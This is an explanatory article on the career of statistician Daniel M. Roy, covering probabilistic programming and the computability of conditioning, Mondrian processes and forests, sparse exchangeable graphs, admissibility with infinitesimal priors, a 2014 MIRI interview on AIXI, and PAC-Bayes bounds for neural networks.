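# Daniel M. Roy: a career from probabilistic programming to learning theory

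## Probabilistic programming and computability at MIT, to 2011

Daniel M. Roy is a computer scientist and statistician who studies the mathematical foundations of prediction, inference and decision-making under uncertainty. He is a professor of statistics at the University of Toronto. According to his homepage, he stepped down as Research Director of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, on 31 December 2025 to join Google DeepMind in London as a visiting researcher.

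Roy earned all three of his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): an S.B. in 2004, an M.Eng. in 2006 and a Ph.D. in 2011. His earliest papers, written with the MIT computer scientist Martin Rinard, were about software that keeps running despite its own bugs and had little to do with probability. Two papers from 2004 deal with keeping servers available and with eliminating buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. In his dissertation, *Computability, inference and modeling in probabilistic programming* (2011), Roy credits Rinard with pushing him to apply for the doctorate. Leslie Kaelbling, a professor of computer science and engineering, supervised the dissertation. Much of the work in it grew out of his connection to Josh Tenenbaum's Computational Cognitive Science group, whose members model human learning as statistical inference.

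### Distributions, conditioning and programs

A probability distribution assigns a probability to every outcome of an uncertain process or, where the outcomes are real numbers, to every range of them. Conditioning updates a distribution given that some quantity took a particular value. If the observed event C has positive probability, the probability of an event A given C is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of C. Bayesian statistics treats learning from data as conditioning. A statistician starts with a distribution over the unknown quantities, called the prior, and conditions on the data to get a new distribution over them, called the posterior.

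Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum (2012), in *Towards Common-Sense Reasoning via Conditional Simulation*, illustrate this with a toy model of medical diagnosis that uses invented numbers. A patient has each of eleven diseases independently with some small probability. Each disease present may cause any of seven symptoms, and a symptom may also occur without being caused by a listed disease. Before any symptoms are known, a patient is more than eleven times as likely to have no listed disease as to have influenza alone. If the patient has a fever and a sore neck, influenza alone becomes about 42 times as likely as no listed disease, and meningitis alone about 6 times as likely.

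A full table of probabilities for these 18 yes-or-no facts would need 262,143 entries. The model needs only 95 numbers and a short procedure for generating the facts at random. Such a procedure is a probabilistic program, meaning one that makes random choices and so defines a probability distribution over its outputs. Graphical models, the standard notation at the time, show variables as dots and direct dependencies as arrows. Programs handle recursion routinely, but Roy argued in his dissertation that these diagrams are poorly suited to language, communication and planning, where the structure is recursive and may have no fixed size.

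Probabilistic programming was also meant to save labour. Statisticians usually derived and coded a new inference algorithm by hand for each model. If models were written as programs, one general procedure might do the conditioning for all of them.

### Church and the QUERY operator

Roy joined Noah Goodman, Vikash Mansinghka, Keith Bonawitz and Tenenbaum in designing a language on this plan, which they presented in 2008 and named after the logician Alonzo Church. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012), the online edition of that conference paper, describes the language, which is built on Lisp, a family of programming languages descended from Church's lambda calculus. Its two main operations are "eval", which runs an expression and returns one random sample from it, and "query", which returns a sample subject to a condition. For two coin flips, given that at least one came up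 heads, "query" returns each of the three remaining combinations a third of the time.

Church also gave a new use to memoization, an old programming technique that stores the result of a function call so that the computer need not repeat the work. Memoization only saves time in ordinary programs, but it changes the meaning of a random program. Two calls to a fair coin agree half the time, while two calls to a memoized coin always agree. This lets a program give objects lasting properties. For example, whether it rained on Tuesday can be random but stay the same every time the program looks it up. A looser variant sometimes reuses an old value and sometimes draws a new one, so a few lines of code can sort data into groups without fixing the number of groups in advance.

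The simplest way to carry out a query is guess-and-check, which Freer and colleagues describe as an abstract machine, QUERY, that takes two programs. One generates a possible world, and the other checks whether that world fits the data.

1. Run the check on a fresh supply of random bits.
2. If it passes, run the generating program on the same bits and return its output.
3. If it fails, throw the bits away and start again.

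The accepted outputs follow the posterior distribution exactly, but the running time depends on how improbable the data are. An event of probability p takes 1/p attempts on average. If the program draws a whole number from 1 to 180 and the condition requires divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, one draw in thirty passes, so the loop runs thirty times on average. If the data are a particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips, each run reproduces it with probability 1/2²⁰, so QUERY needs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) runs on average. Another 20 flips would raise the average to more than a trillion. Freer and colleagues therefore offer QUERY as a definition of the right answer and leave the task of computing it faster to other algorithms.

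The first implementation, MIT-Church, instead searched over execution histories. A history records every random choice the program made during a run and everything that followed from each choice. Starting from a history that satisfies the condition, the algorithm picks one random choice, proposes a new value for it, and updates the rest of the history to match. For instance, if changing a coin flip sends the program down a different branch, the algorithm discards the old branch and runs the new one. It then accepts or rejects the new history by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which weighs how probable the old and new histories are and how likely the algorithm is to propose moving from each to the other. Over many steps, the distribution of visited histories approaches the posterior. Because each attempt changes one choice and keeps the others, the search can make use of near misses.

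Goodman and colleagues tested this on small examples, such as inferring from wet grass whether it had rained or the sprinkler had been on. They acknowledged that the system was too slow for typical machine learning, and they had not yet extended the search to programs with memoization. *Venture* (2014), which presents a later language, describes Church as the most extreme case of trading efficiency for expressiveness. Church's design had a more lasting influence than its implementation. *Affine Monads and Lazy Structures for Bayesian Programming* (2022) places the languages Anglican, WebPPL and Turing in Church's tradition.

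### What no program can compute

Speed was one worry about a universal inference procedure. Roy's main theoretical question was whether such a procedure could exist at all.

A distribution is computable if some program can draw exact samples from it, given a source of random bits. For a real number, "exact" means that the program can keep producing correct digits for as long as needed. The most expressive probabilistic languages can all describe exactly the computable distributions. Conditioning becomes a problem when the observed quantity is continuous, because any single real value then has probability zero. The ratio that defines conditioning becomes zero divided by zero, and guess-and-check never returns. One can accept runs that land within a small distance of the observed value, but someone has to decide how small that distance should be.

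Roy took this up with the mathematicians Nathanael Ackerman and Cameron Freer. *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) starts with a simple example of a conditional probability that a program cannot compute. A fair coin is flipped. If it lands heads, X is a random rational number between 0 and 1; if it lands tails, X is drawn uniformly from that interval, which makes it irrational with probability one. A program can easily sample the coin flip and X together. Given X, the probability of heads is 1 if X is rational and 0 if it is irrational. But a program has to answer after reading finitely many digits of X, and every finite string of digits begins both rational and irrational numbers.

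The central theorem shows that there are two computable random variables W and Y, with values between 0 and 1, such that the distribution of Y given W = w varies continuously with w outside a set of probability zero. No program computes that distribution, even if the program is allowed to fail on a set of probability zero. This answers a statistician who could fairly dismiss the earlier example because its answer jumps at every point and nobody models real data that way.

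The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The construction hides the answers to that problem inside a posterior. It is easiest to follow with a whole number N in place of Y:

1. List all programs as number 0, number 1 and so on, and draw N at random so that N = n has probability (4/5) × (1/5)ⁿ.
2. Write out the binary digits of a number X by flipping a fair coin, and run program N alongside, one step per digit.
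3. If program N halts at step k, choose digit k with a biased coin that gives 0 two-thirds of the time. Every later digit is fair again.

Sampling N and X is plainly possible. To produce digit k one runs program N for k steps, and nobody has to know whether it will ever halt. Conditioning runs in the opposite direction. Given the exact value x of X, how probable is each n? Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of n by the density of X at x given n (roughly, how strongly that program favours values near x), then divides by the sum of these products over all programs. The density takes one of three values:

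| Program n | Density at x, given N = n | Three times the density, aₙ |
|---|---|---|
| never halts | 1 | 3 |
| halts at step k, and digit k of x is 0 | 4/3 | 4 |
| halts at step k, and digit k of x is 1 | 2/3 | 2 |

Apart from a constant factor of 4/15, the sum in the denominator is

a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + a₃/125 + …

This is a number in base 5 whose digits are all 2, 3 or 4, and digit n is 3 exactly when program n runs forever. The terms after a₀ add between one half and one, so the total lies between 2.5 and 3 if a₀ is 2, between 3.5 and 4 if it is 3, and between 4.5 and 5 if it is 4. An approximation accurate to better than a quarter is therefore enough to determine a₀. Subtracting a₀ and multiplying by 5 gives a number whose first digit is a₁, which can be found in the same way.

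Suppose a program could compute the probability that N = 0 given X = x. The numerator in Bayes' rule depends on a single fixed fact about program 0, so we could recover the denominator and, from it, the behaviour of every program on the list. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The full proof works with sets of x values, since a program might fail at particular points. It rules out any program that succeeds on a set of x values whose probability is above 5/6.

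This failure differs from the 20 coin flips, which take a million runs but can be finished given enough time. A general conditioning algorithm, however slow, would have to handle this N and X too. The interviewer opens *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with the abstract, which accordingly rules out general inference algorithms, "even inefficient ones".

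Ackerman and colleagues rebuilt the example so that the conditional probabilities are infinitely differentiable everywhere, and showed that conditioning still encodes the halting problem, so smoothness does not make conditioning computable. They also showed that a general program cannot guarantee even partial answers. For any program that never outputs a false statement, they show how to rewrite the description of a given distribution, without changing the distribution itself, so that the program outputs no informative fact about the posterior at a chosen point.

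### Where conditioning remains possible

Ackerman and colleagues prove that conditioning is computable in several broad settings. This helps explain why statisticians can routinely condition on continuous data despite the theorem.

With discrete data, where each possible observation has positive probability, guess-and-check already works. With continuous data, Bayes' rule works if the observation has a bounded density given the unknowns and a program can compute that density. The counterexample's densities exist and are very simple, but no program can compute them, because telling 1 from 4/3 or 2/3 requires knowing whether program n halts.

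Measurement noise supplies such a density in many scientific models. Suppose a reading is X = U + E, where U is the true quantity and E is an independent error with a bounded, computable density. The density of a reading x given a true value u is then the error density at x − u, and conditioning on the reading is computable however badly behaved U is. A computable noise distribution with a bounded, sufficiently smooth density is enough.

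Even the counterexample becomes computable when any nonzero amount of Gaussian noise is added to X. As the noise shrinks, the noisy posterior approaches the exact one. But no program can determine in general how small the noise must be to bring the two within a chosen distance of each other, because that would amount to computing the exact posterior. Guess-and-check with a tolerance has the same limitation: it may well converge, but no general method can determine how close it has come.

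The theorem is therefore only a weak objection to practical inference. It shows that no single algorithm can condition every computable distribution, and its proof uses a distribution built to defeat such an algorithm. Freer and colleagues judge that QUERY covers nearly all situations that arise in practice. They offer no survey to support this, though the density and noise results do cover most textbook models. Because no algorithm supports every case of conditioning, language designers must choose which special cases to support, as Roy wrote in his dissertation.

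The positive results also do not establish how quickly conditioning can be done. For example, a random string of bits can be scrambled with a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Conditioning on the output is computable because everything is finite, but under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can sample the original string. Most of the practical difficulty of Bayesian inference concerns efficiency rather than computability.

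### Exchangeable data

Another positive case involves exchangeability, a form of symmetry in which reordering the data does not change its probability. Pólya's urn, a textbook example, starts with one red ball and one black one. At each turn someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4. Both equal 1/12, even though each draw changes the probabilities for the next.

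De Finetti's theorem, a classic result in probability theory, establishes that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by drawing a distribution at random and then drawing each item independently from it. For the urn, this means picking a number p uniformly between 0 and 1 and repeatedly flipping a coin that lands red with probability p. The de Finetti measure is the distribution of the hidden first draw.

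Freer and Roy proved in 2009 that, for sequences of real numbers, an algorithm can convert a program for the sequence into a program for the hidden draw, and vice versa. The distribution of the hidden draw, called the de Finetti measure, is therefore computable exactly when the distribution of the sequence is. The share of red balls converges to p, but the algorithm can't rely on this alone, because a program can't in general compute how long it has to wait for an accurate estimate.

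Freer and Roy's proof recovers the distribution of p from the averages of its powers. The chance that the first k balls are all red is 1/(k + 1), which is also the average of pᵏ when p is uniform. Such probabilities can be computed from the program that generates the sequence, and they give the average of every power of p, and so of every polynomial in p. Polynomials that approximate a step function then give the probability that p lies in any chosen interval. For cases where the hidden distribution may concentrate on single points, Freer and Roy adapted a randomized algorithm that avoids those points with probability one.

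The converted program can generate all its draws in parallel, whereas the urn program has to generate them one after another because each depends on those before it. In a 2010 paper, Freer and Roy also used the result to turn a program for an exchangeable sequence into a rule for computing the posterior distribution of the hidden draw. That rule applies to many models that have no density, where the usual form of Bayes' rule cannot be used.

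### The dissertation

Roy combined this work in his dissertation and added a chapter on the Mondrian process, a random way of partitioning space that he had developed with Yee Whye Teh. Teh sat on the doctoral committee with Kaelbling, Tenenbaum and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. Roy describes the research throughout as joint work and traces the theorems on conditioning and exchangeability to practical questions that came up while the group was building Church.

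The dissertation won a George M. Sprowls Award, MIT's prize for the best doctoral theses in computer science. Seven theses received the award that year, six of them by students at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), according to the laboratory's notice *CSAIL Students Honored For Outstanding Doctoral Theses*. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group reported the award on 17 November 2011 in *Dan Roy receives dissertation award*.

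## Cambridge and the first years in Toronto: random structures and foundations of statistics

Roy moved to the University of Cambridge in the spring of 2011 as a Newton International Fellow of the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. He joined Zoubin Ghahramani's Machine Learning Group in the Department of Engineering. The group's page dates his arrival to March, while his University of Toronto staff profile, *Daniel Roy*, dates the fellowship from April 2011 to April 2013. He also held a research fellowship at Emmanuel College from October 2011 until July 2014, when he became an assistant professor of statistics at Toronto.

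The first Toronto course that Roy lists on his homepage, for autumn 2014, covered statistical models of networks, graphs and other relational structures, which were also the subject of much of his research at the time. De Finetti's theorem gives statisticians a standard way to model a list whose order does not matter, but data such as social networks or tables of trade between countries do not form a list.

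### The Mondrian process

Roy and Teh had taken up this problem in *The Mondrian Process* in 2008, while Roy was still at MIT. One of their examples used tables from 1984 showing which of 24 countries imported food, fuel and other goods from which others. Statisticians often analyse such tables by grouping countries that trade in similar ways. The usual models grouped the rows and columns separately, which divides the table into a regular grid. A fine division needed in one corner then also runs through parts of the table where the data have no such detail. Roy and Teh wanted random partitions whose cuts could stop partway, like the lines in Piet Mondrian's abstract paintings.

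Their process starts with a box and a time budget:

1. Draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate is the sum of the box's side lengths. At rate r, the wait averages 1/r and exceeds t with probability e^(−rt).
2. If the wait is longer than the remaining budget, leave the box whole.
3. Otherwise, pick a point uniformly along the combined lengths of the sides and cut straight across the box there.
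4. Repeat the procedure separately in each part with whatever budget is left.

A 2-by-1 box has rate 3, so with a budget of 1 it has a probability of e^(−3), or about 5%, of staying whole. If the first cut instead comes at time 0.2 and divides the longer side at 0.5, the smaller part measures 0.5 by 1 and has rate 1.5, and the larger measures 1.5 by 1 and has rate 2.5. With 0.8 of the budget left, their probabilities of staying whole are about 30% and 14%. Starting from the original box, the procedure produces an average of (1 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 6 parts.

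These rates make the process consistent, meaning that the cuts inside any smaller box have the same distribution as if the process had run on that box alone. For example, the left half of the 2-by-1 box is a unit square, and cuts hit it at rate 2, the sum of its side lengths. The other cuts arrive at rate 1 and fall in the right half. They leave the square intact inside a smaller box, where cuts still hit it at rate 2. One can therefore run the process on a small region and enlarge the region later without redoing the earlier cuts.

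### Mondrian forests

In *Mondrian Forests*, Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2014) used this property to update a classifier as data arrive. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether the third feature is above 0.5. Each test cuts the space of possible examples in two, so the finished tree divides it into boxes. A random forest averages the predictions of many randomised trees. The most popular versions train on a complete dataset and have to be retrained when new data arrive. Online versions, which take examples one at a time, needed more data to reach the same accuracy.

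In a Mondrian forest, the cuts of each tree come from a Mondrian process. Each node of the tree stores the time of its cut and the smallest box containing the training examples that reached it, and the cut applies only inside that box. When a new example arrives, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree:

1. Measure how far the example lies outside the node's box, adding up the distances for all features.
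2. Draw an exponential waiting time with that total as its rate, counting from the time of the cut above.
3. If the wait ends before the node's own cut, insert a new cut above it, in the gap between the old box and the new example.
4. Otherwise, stretch the box and its cut to include the example, then move to the part where the example falls and repeat.

In the paper's illustration, the existing cut has time 2.42 and the new draw gives 1.01, so the new cut goes above the old one. Earlier online trees could only grow by splitting their lowest boxes, so early mistakes stayed in place. A Mondrian tree grown one example at a time has exactly the same distribution as one trained on all the data together, whatever the order of the examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues knew of no earlier online forest with this property.

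They compared forests of 100 trees on four standard datasets, feeding in the training data in 100 portions and averaging over five runs. On three of the datasets, with 3,104 to 15,000 training examples, Mondrian forests came very close to the accuracy of conventional forests trained on the same data, and were clearly more accurate than an established online method given the same share of the data. Mondrian forests also trained at least ten times faster than that method or conventional forests retrained after each portion. When N examples arrive one by one, the computation grows as N log N for a Mondrian forest and as N² log N for a conventional forest retrained each time. The timings compare the researchers' own Python programs and leave out a widely used library written in optimised C, so they reflect the algorithms more than the software people would have used.

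The fourth dataset, of DNA sequences, had 180 features, many of them irrelevant. Conventional forests choose cuts that separate the classes well, whereas a Mondrian forest places its cuts without using the labels, so many of them fall on irrelevant features. It did worse than the standard random forest on this dataset, but improved significantly when the researchers kept only the 60 most relevant features. This weakness is hard to separate from the method's main advantage, because the update rule relies on cuts that do not depend on the labels.

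Researchers later supplied theory that the 2014 paper lacked. *Universal consistency and minimax rates for online Mondrian Forests* (2017) proves that, for functions that do not change too abruptly, a modified Mondrian forest learns at the minimax rate, the best rate any method can guarantee in the worst case. *AMF* (2019) develops another online variant.

### Exchangeable arrays and graphs

At Cambridge, Roy also wrote *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (Orbanz and Roy, 2013), a survey with the statistician Peter Orbanz on modelling tables and networks in general. They start from the symmetry behind de Finetti's theorem and consider what should replace it when the data are not a list.

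How a table can be shuffled without changing anything that matters depends on the data. In a table of film ratings, the rows are viewers and the columns are films, so the two can be shuffled separately. In a table of friendships, the rows and columns list the same people, so any shuffle has to reorder both in the same way. A network is exchangeable if renumbering its members leaves its distribution unchanged. Requiring that the individual links can be shuffled as well would be too strong, because it would leave only a model with a single adjustable number, the probability that any two people are linked.

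David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently proved the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem in the late 1970s. For networks, it establishes that every infinite exchangeable graph can be generated in three steps:

1. Choose, possibly at random, a symmetric function W that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a probability. Mathematicians call W a graphon.
2. Give each person i a hidden number Uᵢ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
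3. Link each pair i and j independently with probability W(Uᵢ, Uⱼ).

One way to choose such a function for a table is to cut the unit square into blocks with the Mondrian process and give each block its own link probability.

The theorem also reveals a serious limitation of these models. Orbanz and Roy illustrate it with the graphon W(x, y) = min(x, y), whose average value is 1/3. Any two people are then linked with probability 1/3, however large the network is, so in a network of a million people the average person would have about 333,000 friends. For any graphon, the average value is the expected fraction of pairs that are linked. If it is zero, the graph has no links, and otherwise the number of links grows with the square of the number of people. Real social networks have links, but the number grows more slowly than that. Orbanz and Roy therefore call exchangeable graph models "inherently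 misspecified" for networks, even though researchers use them widely.

One way round this is to multiply every link probability by a factor that shrinks as the network grows, such as 1/n for n people. That amounts to generating a dense graph and deleting links at random. It gives the right number of links but not the typical structure of real networks, in which a few members have far more links than most. Orbanz and Roy left open the problem of finding a symmetry that leads to useful models of sparse networks.

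### Sparse graphs

Roy worked on the problem in Toronto with his doctoral student Victor Veitch. *The Class of Random Graphs Arising from Exchangeable Random Measures* (Veitch and Roy, 2015) builds on a model by François Caron and Emily Fox that represents a network as random points in a plane, with each point standing for a link. Olav Kallenberg had already characterised all such point patterns whose distribution stays the same under relabelling. Veitch and Roy translated his theorem into a statement about graphs and worked out what the graphs look like.

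In the classical model, the number of people is fixed and everyone counts, including those with no links. Veitch and Roy instead scatter infinitely many candidates at random over a quadrant of the plane. Each candidate's two coordinates, a label and a hidden value, can be any positive numbers. Two candidates are linked with a probability W that depends on their hidden values. A graph of size ν consists of the candidates with labels below ν that have a link to at least one other candidate in that set. As ν grows, previously excluded candidates gain a first link and enter the graph. Most of them have few links, which lets the number of members grow faster than in the classical model.

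The expected number of links is always proportional to ν². How sparse the graph is depends on how fast W falls towards zero as the hidden values grow:

| Link probability W(x, y) | Members grow as | Links among v members grow as |
|---|---|---|
| zero beyond some fixed hidden value | ν | v² (dense) |
| e^(−x) e^(−y) | ν log ν | (v / log v)² |
| 1 / ((x + 1)² (y + 1)²) | ν^1.5 | v^(4/3) |

The top row is essentially the classical model, so the new class contains the old one. In the bottom row, multiplying ν by 100 gives 10,000 times as many links and 1,000 times as many members, so the share of possible links that are present falls by a factor of 100. In a large graph of this kind, half the members have exactly one link, an eighth have two and a sixteenth have three. The probability of having k links falls off roughly as k^(−1.5), a power law like those often reported for real networks. Veitch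 and Roy also showed that when W is a product f(x)f(y), as in the lower two rows, nearly all members of a large graph belong to one connected group.

The general model has two more components, one producing isolated pairs and the other producing stars, in which many members are linked only to one central member. Veitch and Roy call the full specification a graphex.

The graphs are sparse in a weaker sense than Orbanz and Roy had used. In their survey, Orbanz and Roy required the number of links to grow no faster than the number of members, so the average number of links per member stays bounded. Veitch and Roy require only that the fraction of possible links that exist shrink to zero. In the bottom row of the table, the average number of links per member still rises tenfold whenever the membership rises a thousandfold. That is far slower than in a dense graph, but it is not clear that friendships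 grow this way.

A statistician also needs to know when the model is appropriate and how to fit it. Veitch and Roy (2016), in *Sampling and Estimation for (Sparse) Exchangeable Graphs*, interpreted the model through a sampling scheme that includes each member of a large network independently with probability p, then discards anyone with no link to another sampled member. Applied to a graph of size s, this scheme produces a graph with the same distribution as one of size ps, so the size parameter behaves like a sample size.

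To estimate W, they draw the observed network as a grid of square pixels, each 1/s wide, with black for linked pairs and white for the rest. As s grows, the distribution of graphs generated from this picture approaches that of graphs generated from the true model. If s is unknown, the data determine the picture only up to its scale.

Christian Borgs, Jennifer Chayes, Henry Cohn and Nina Holden characterised the same class of graphs in parallel work. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, including Veitch, then showed in *Sampling perspectives on sparse exchangeable graphs* (2017) that the symmetry assumption, which they call "somewhat cryptic", is equivalent to an invariance under this kind of sampling. Network researchers can check that invariance against how they collected their data. The framework is still current; *Partially Observed Sparse Graphs* (2026) cites the 2015 paper.

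### Admissible procedures and infinitesimal priors

Roy's work with another Toronto doctoral student, Haosui Duanmu, concerned the more basic question of how to judge a statistical method. It belongs to decision theory, which Abraham Wald founded in the mid-twentieth century. A decision procedure is a rule for turning data into an estimate or some other action. Its risk at a value θ of the unknown quantity is its average loss when θ is the truth. Wald's theory uses three further definitions:

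- One procedure dominates another if its risk is never larger and is smaller for at least one θ.
- A procedure is admissible if no available procedure dominates it.
- A procedure is Bayes if there is some prior distribution over θ for which no available procedure has a lower average risk.

Admissibility is a weak requirement. Guessing 7 regardless of the data is usually admissible, because no other procedure can do better when the true answer is 7. It is also Bayes, for a prior that puts all its probability on 7. Wald proved that under strong mathematical conditions every admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior.

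Without those conditions, an admissible estimator may not be Bayes. In a textbook example, θ can be any real number and the data are a single measurement x of θ, with Gaussian error of variance 1. Under squared-error loss, estimating θ by x is admissible but not Bayes for any prior. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance v, the best estimate is x multiplied by v/(v + 1), which is 0.99x when v = 99. The factor approaches 1 as v grows but never reaches it.

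The link can also fail in the other direction. If a prior gives some values of θ zero probability, a procedure can do needlessly badly at those values without raising its average risk. This could not happen if every value had positive probability, because a dominating procedure would be at least as good everywhere and better somewhere, so its average risk would be lower. But no ordinary prior can give positive probability to every real number, since only countably many can have it if the total is to be 1.

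Nonstandard analysis avoids this problem by adding infinitesimals to the real numbers. A positive infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n, and the usual rules of arithmetic still hold. Duanmu and Roy first used these numbers to characterise extended admissibility, which rules out a procedure only if another procedure does better by a fixed margin at every θ.

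Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) later proved, in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, that a procedure is admissible exactly when it is Bayes among ordinary procedures for some prior that gives every ordinary value of θ a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The theorem requires none of Wald's conditions, only that the statistician may also choose at random between the available procedures.

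In the measurement example, an infinitely large v makes the best multiplier infinitesimally smaller than 1. Reporting x would do infinitesimally worse than the rule that uses this multiplier, but that rule is excluded because the comparison covers only ordinary procedures.

One half of the proof is the argument about dominating procedures, which works once every value of θ has positive weight. The other half begins by comparing an admissible procedure with finitely many rivals. Finitely many values of θ are enough to show that no mixture of those rivals dominates it, and an ordinary prior on finitely many values makes it Bayes against them. The full problem contains infinitely many such comparisons. If every finite set of them has a prior that satisfies it, a principle of nonstandard analysis called saturation guarantees that one prior satisfies them all.

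The theorem bears on Blyth's method, the technique statisticians most often use to prove admissibility. The method approximates a procedure by a sequence of Bayes procedures, and nobody knew whether it could succeed for every admissible procedure. Duanmu and colleagues showed that a nonstandard version always can, in principle.

They then applied the theorem to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines the averages of two samples that share a mean but may differ in variance. They proved the estimator admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators (those that are right on average). Whether it is admissible among all estimators remained open. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prior exists for any admissible procedure but does not construct it, so hard cases like this one still need their own arguments.

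### The 2014 interview with MIRI

MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, published an interview with Roy on 4 September 2014, two months after he started in Toronto. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, wondered whether QUERY, the guess-and-check machine for conditioning, was a "toy model" that could offer insight into AI even though nobody would build an advanced system that way. He thought of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that no computer can run, as this kind of model.

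Roy told MIRI that he would hesitate to use the phrase. He granted that guess-and-check is too slow for anything but toy datasets, but he valued QUERY as a way to understand conditional probability, particularly for people used to reasoning about programs. QUERY can also describe inference about any process a program can simulate, and his examples included the arrival of spam and the spread of disease.

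He also thought the comparison with AIXI was misleading, because QUERY works within whatever model the user supplies, while AIXI is itself a universal model, meant to cover every environment. Roy found AIXI fascinating and agreed that it would probably predict highly intelligent behaviour if someone could carry out the calculations. But he called it and its approximations "ultimately unsatisfying" because they take full advantage of ignoring how much computation they require. Even Hutter's computable approximation needs resources that grow exponentially. Roy conceded that his own chapter on QUERY also ignored computational requirements, and that no serious proposal for AI could do so indefinitely.

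Roy concluded that AI researchers have to study the particular as well as the universal. He used "particular" to mean the specific world that minds live in and have partly made. He clarified this after Muehlhauser took the word to mean applied, near-term work. People spend their days among buildings and concepts that human minds produced and necessarily find easy to navigate. An AI that exploited such regularities might be more effective. If it matters a great deal that minds and their surroundings shape each other, he said, "we would expect a universal AI to be truly alien".

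His example of the universal was that noise can make an impossible calculation possible. He cited his own result that adding smooth noise to a measurement makes conditioning computable, and work by Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas on physical systems that change over time. No program can compute the long-run statistics of every such system, but a little noise in the dynamics makes them computable. Roy suggested that many theoretical obstacles may disappear in a noisy world.

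## Why trained models work on new data: learning theory from 2017 to 2025

Much of Roy's work from 2017 onwards concerned generalization, how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data from the same source. His main collaborator was Gintare Karolina Dziugaite. She took her doctorate in Ghahramani's group at Cambridge, where Roy had been a fellow, according to *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), the proposal for a contest in predicting generalization that she and Roy helped organize. She worked at Element AI and later at Google DeepMind.

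Neural networks made generalization hard to explain. A network passes an input, such as an image, through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error on that batch. Many networks have far more weights than training examples, so they could fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new data, but in practice they usually do well on it.

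Classical theory could not explain why trained neural networks work on new data. It bounds the gap between training error and true error using the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of models can label in every possible way. For neural networks, the VC dimension is typically at least the number of weights, and the bound is useless unless the training examples outnumber it. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A first layer of just 72 units has 56,448 weights, so the bound on the error exceeds 100%.

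Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had recently shown that such networks can reach almost zero training error even when the labels are random. With two classes, a network trained on random labels is wrong half the time on new data. A guarantee based only on the architecture and the training error must also hold in this case, so it can never guarantee an error below 50%. A better guarantee must also depend on the data or the learned weights.

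### The 2017 bound

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used the PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester had proved in the late 1990s, to bound the error of trained networks on new data. To their knowledge, these were the first explicit nonvacuous bounds (here, bounds below 100%) for trained networks with more weights than training examples.

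The theorem applies to a randomized classifier, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for every prediction. Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution over weights, P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every Q satisfies

kl(ê ‖ e) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ê is the average training error of networks drawn from Q, and e is their average error on new data. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q has moved from P, in units called nats. The lowercase kl is the same measure applied to two error rates, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If Q equals P, nothing has been learned from the data, and ê is an unbiased estimate of e. The further Q moves from P to fit the data, the larger the gap the bound allows between ê and e.

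In a hypothetical case with 55,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats, a training error of 3% and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is (5,000 + ln(55,000/0.05)) / 54,999, or about 0.091. The upper bound on the true error is the largest e for which kl(0.03 ‖ e) stays below 0.091, which is about 16%. Cutting the divergence to 500 nats would lower the bound to about 6%.

A single fixed network has infinite divergence from any smooth P, so the theorem cannot cover it directly. But if the weights can vary a good deal without harming the predictions, Q can be broad and its divergence moderate. Langford and Caruana had used this idea for networks with two hidden units, by testing how far they could move each weight before the training error rose. In a large network hardly any single weight matters on its own, so Dziugaite and Roy optimized all of them together:

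1. Draw random initial weights and centre P on them.
2. Train the network from there with SGD.
3. Let Q add independent Gaussian noise to each trained weight, with a separate variance for each.
4. Adjust the centres and variances by gradient descent to minimize a smooth upper bound on the error.
5. Estimate the training error of Q from 150,000 sampled networks and compute the final bound.

Because the theorem holds for every Q at once, they could search for a good Q after seeing the data. P has to be fixed in advance, except for its variance, which they chose afterwards from a preset list. This made the bound slightly looser.

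They tried this on MNIST with two classes, the digits 0–4 and 5–9. The bounds hold with probability 96.5%:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Test error after SGD | Test error, randomized | Divergence (nats) | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
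| one of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | over 100% |

A fivefold increase in the number of weights raised the bound only from 16% to 22%. The divergence was about forty times as large for a network trained on random labels as for the same network trained on true labels, even though both fit their training data almost perfectly.

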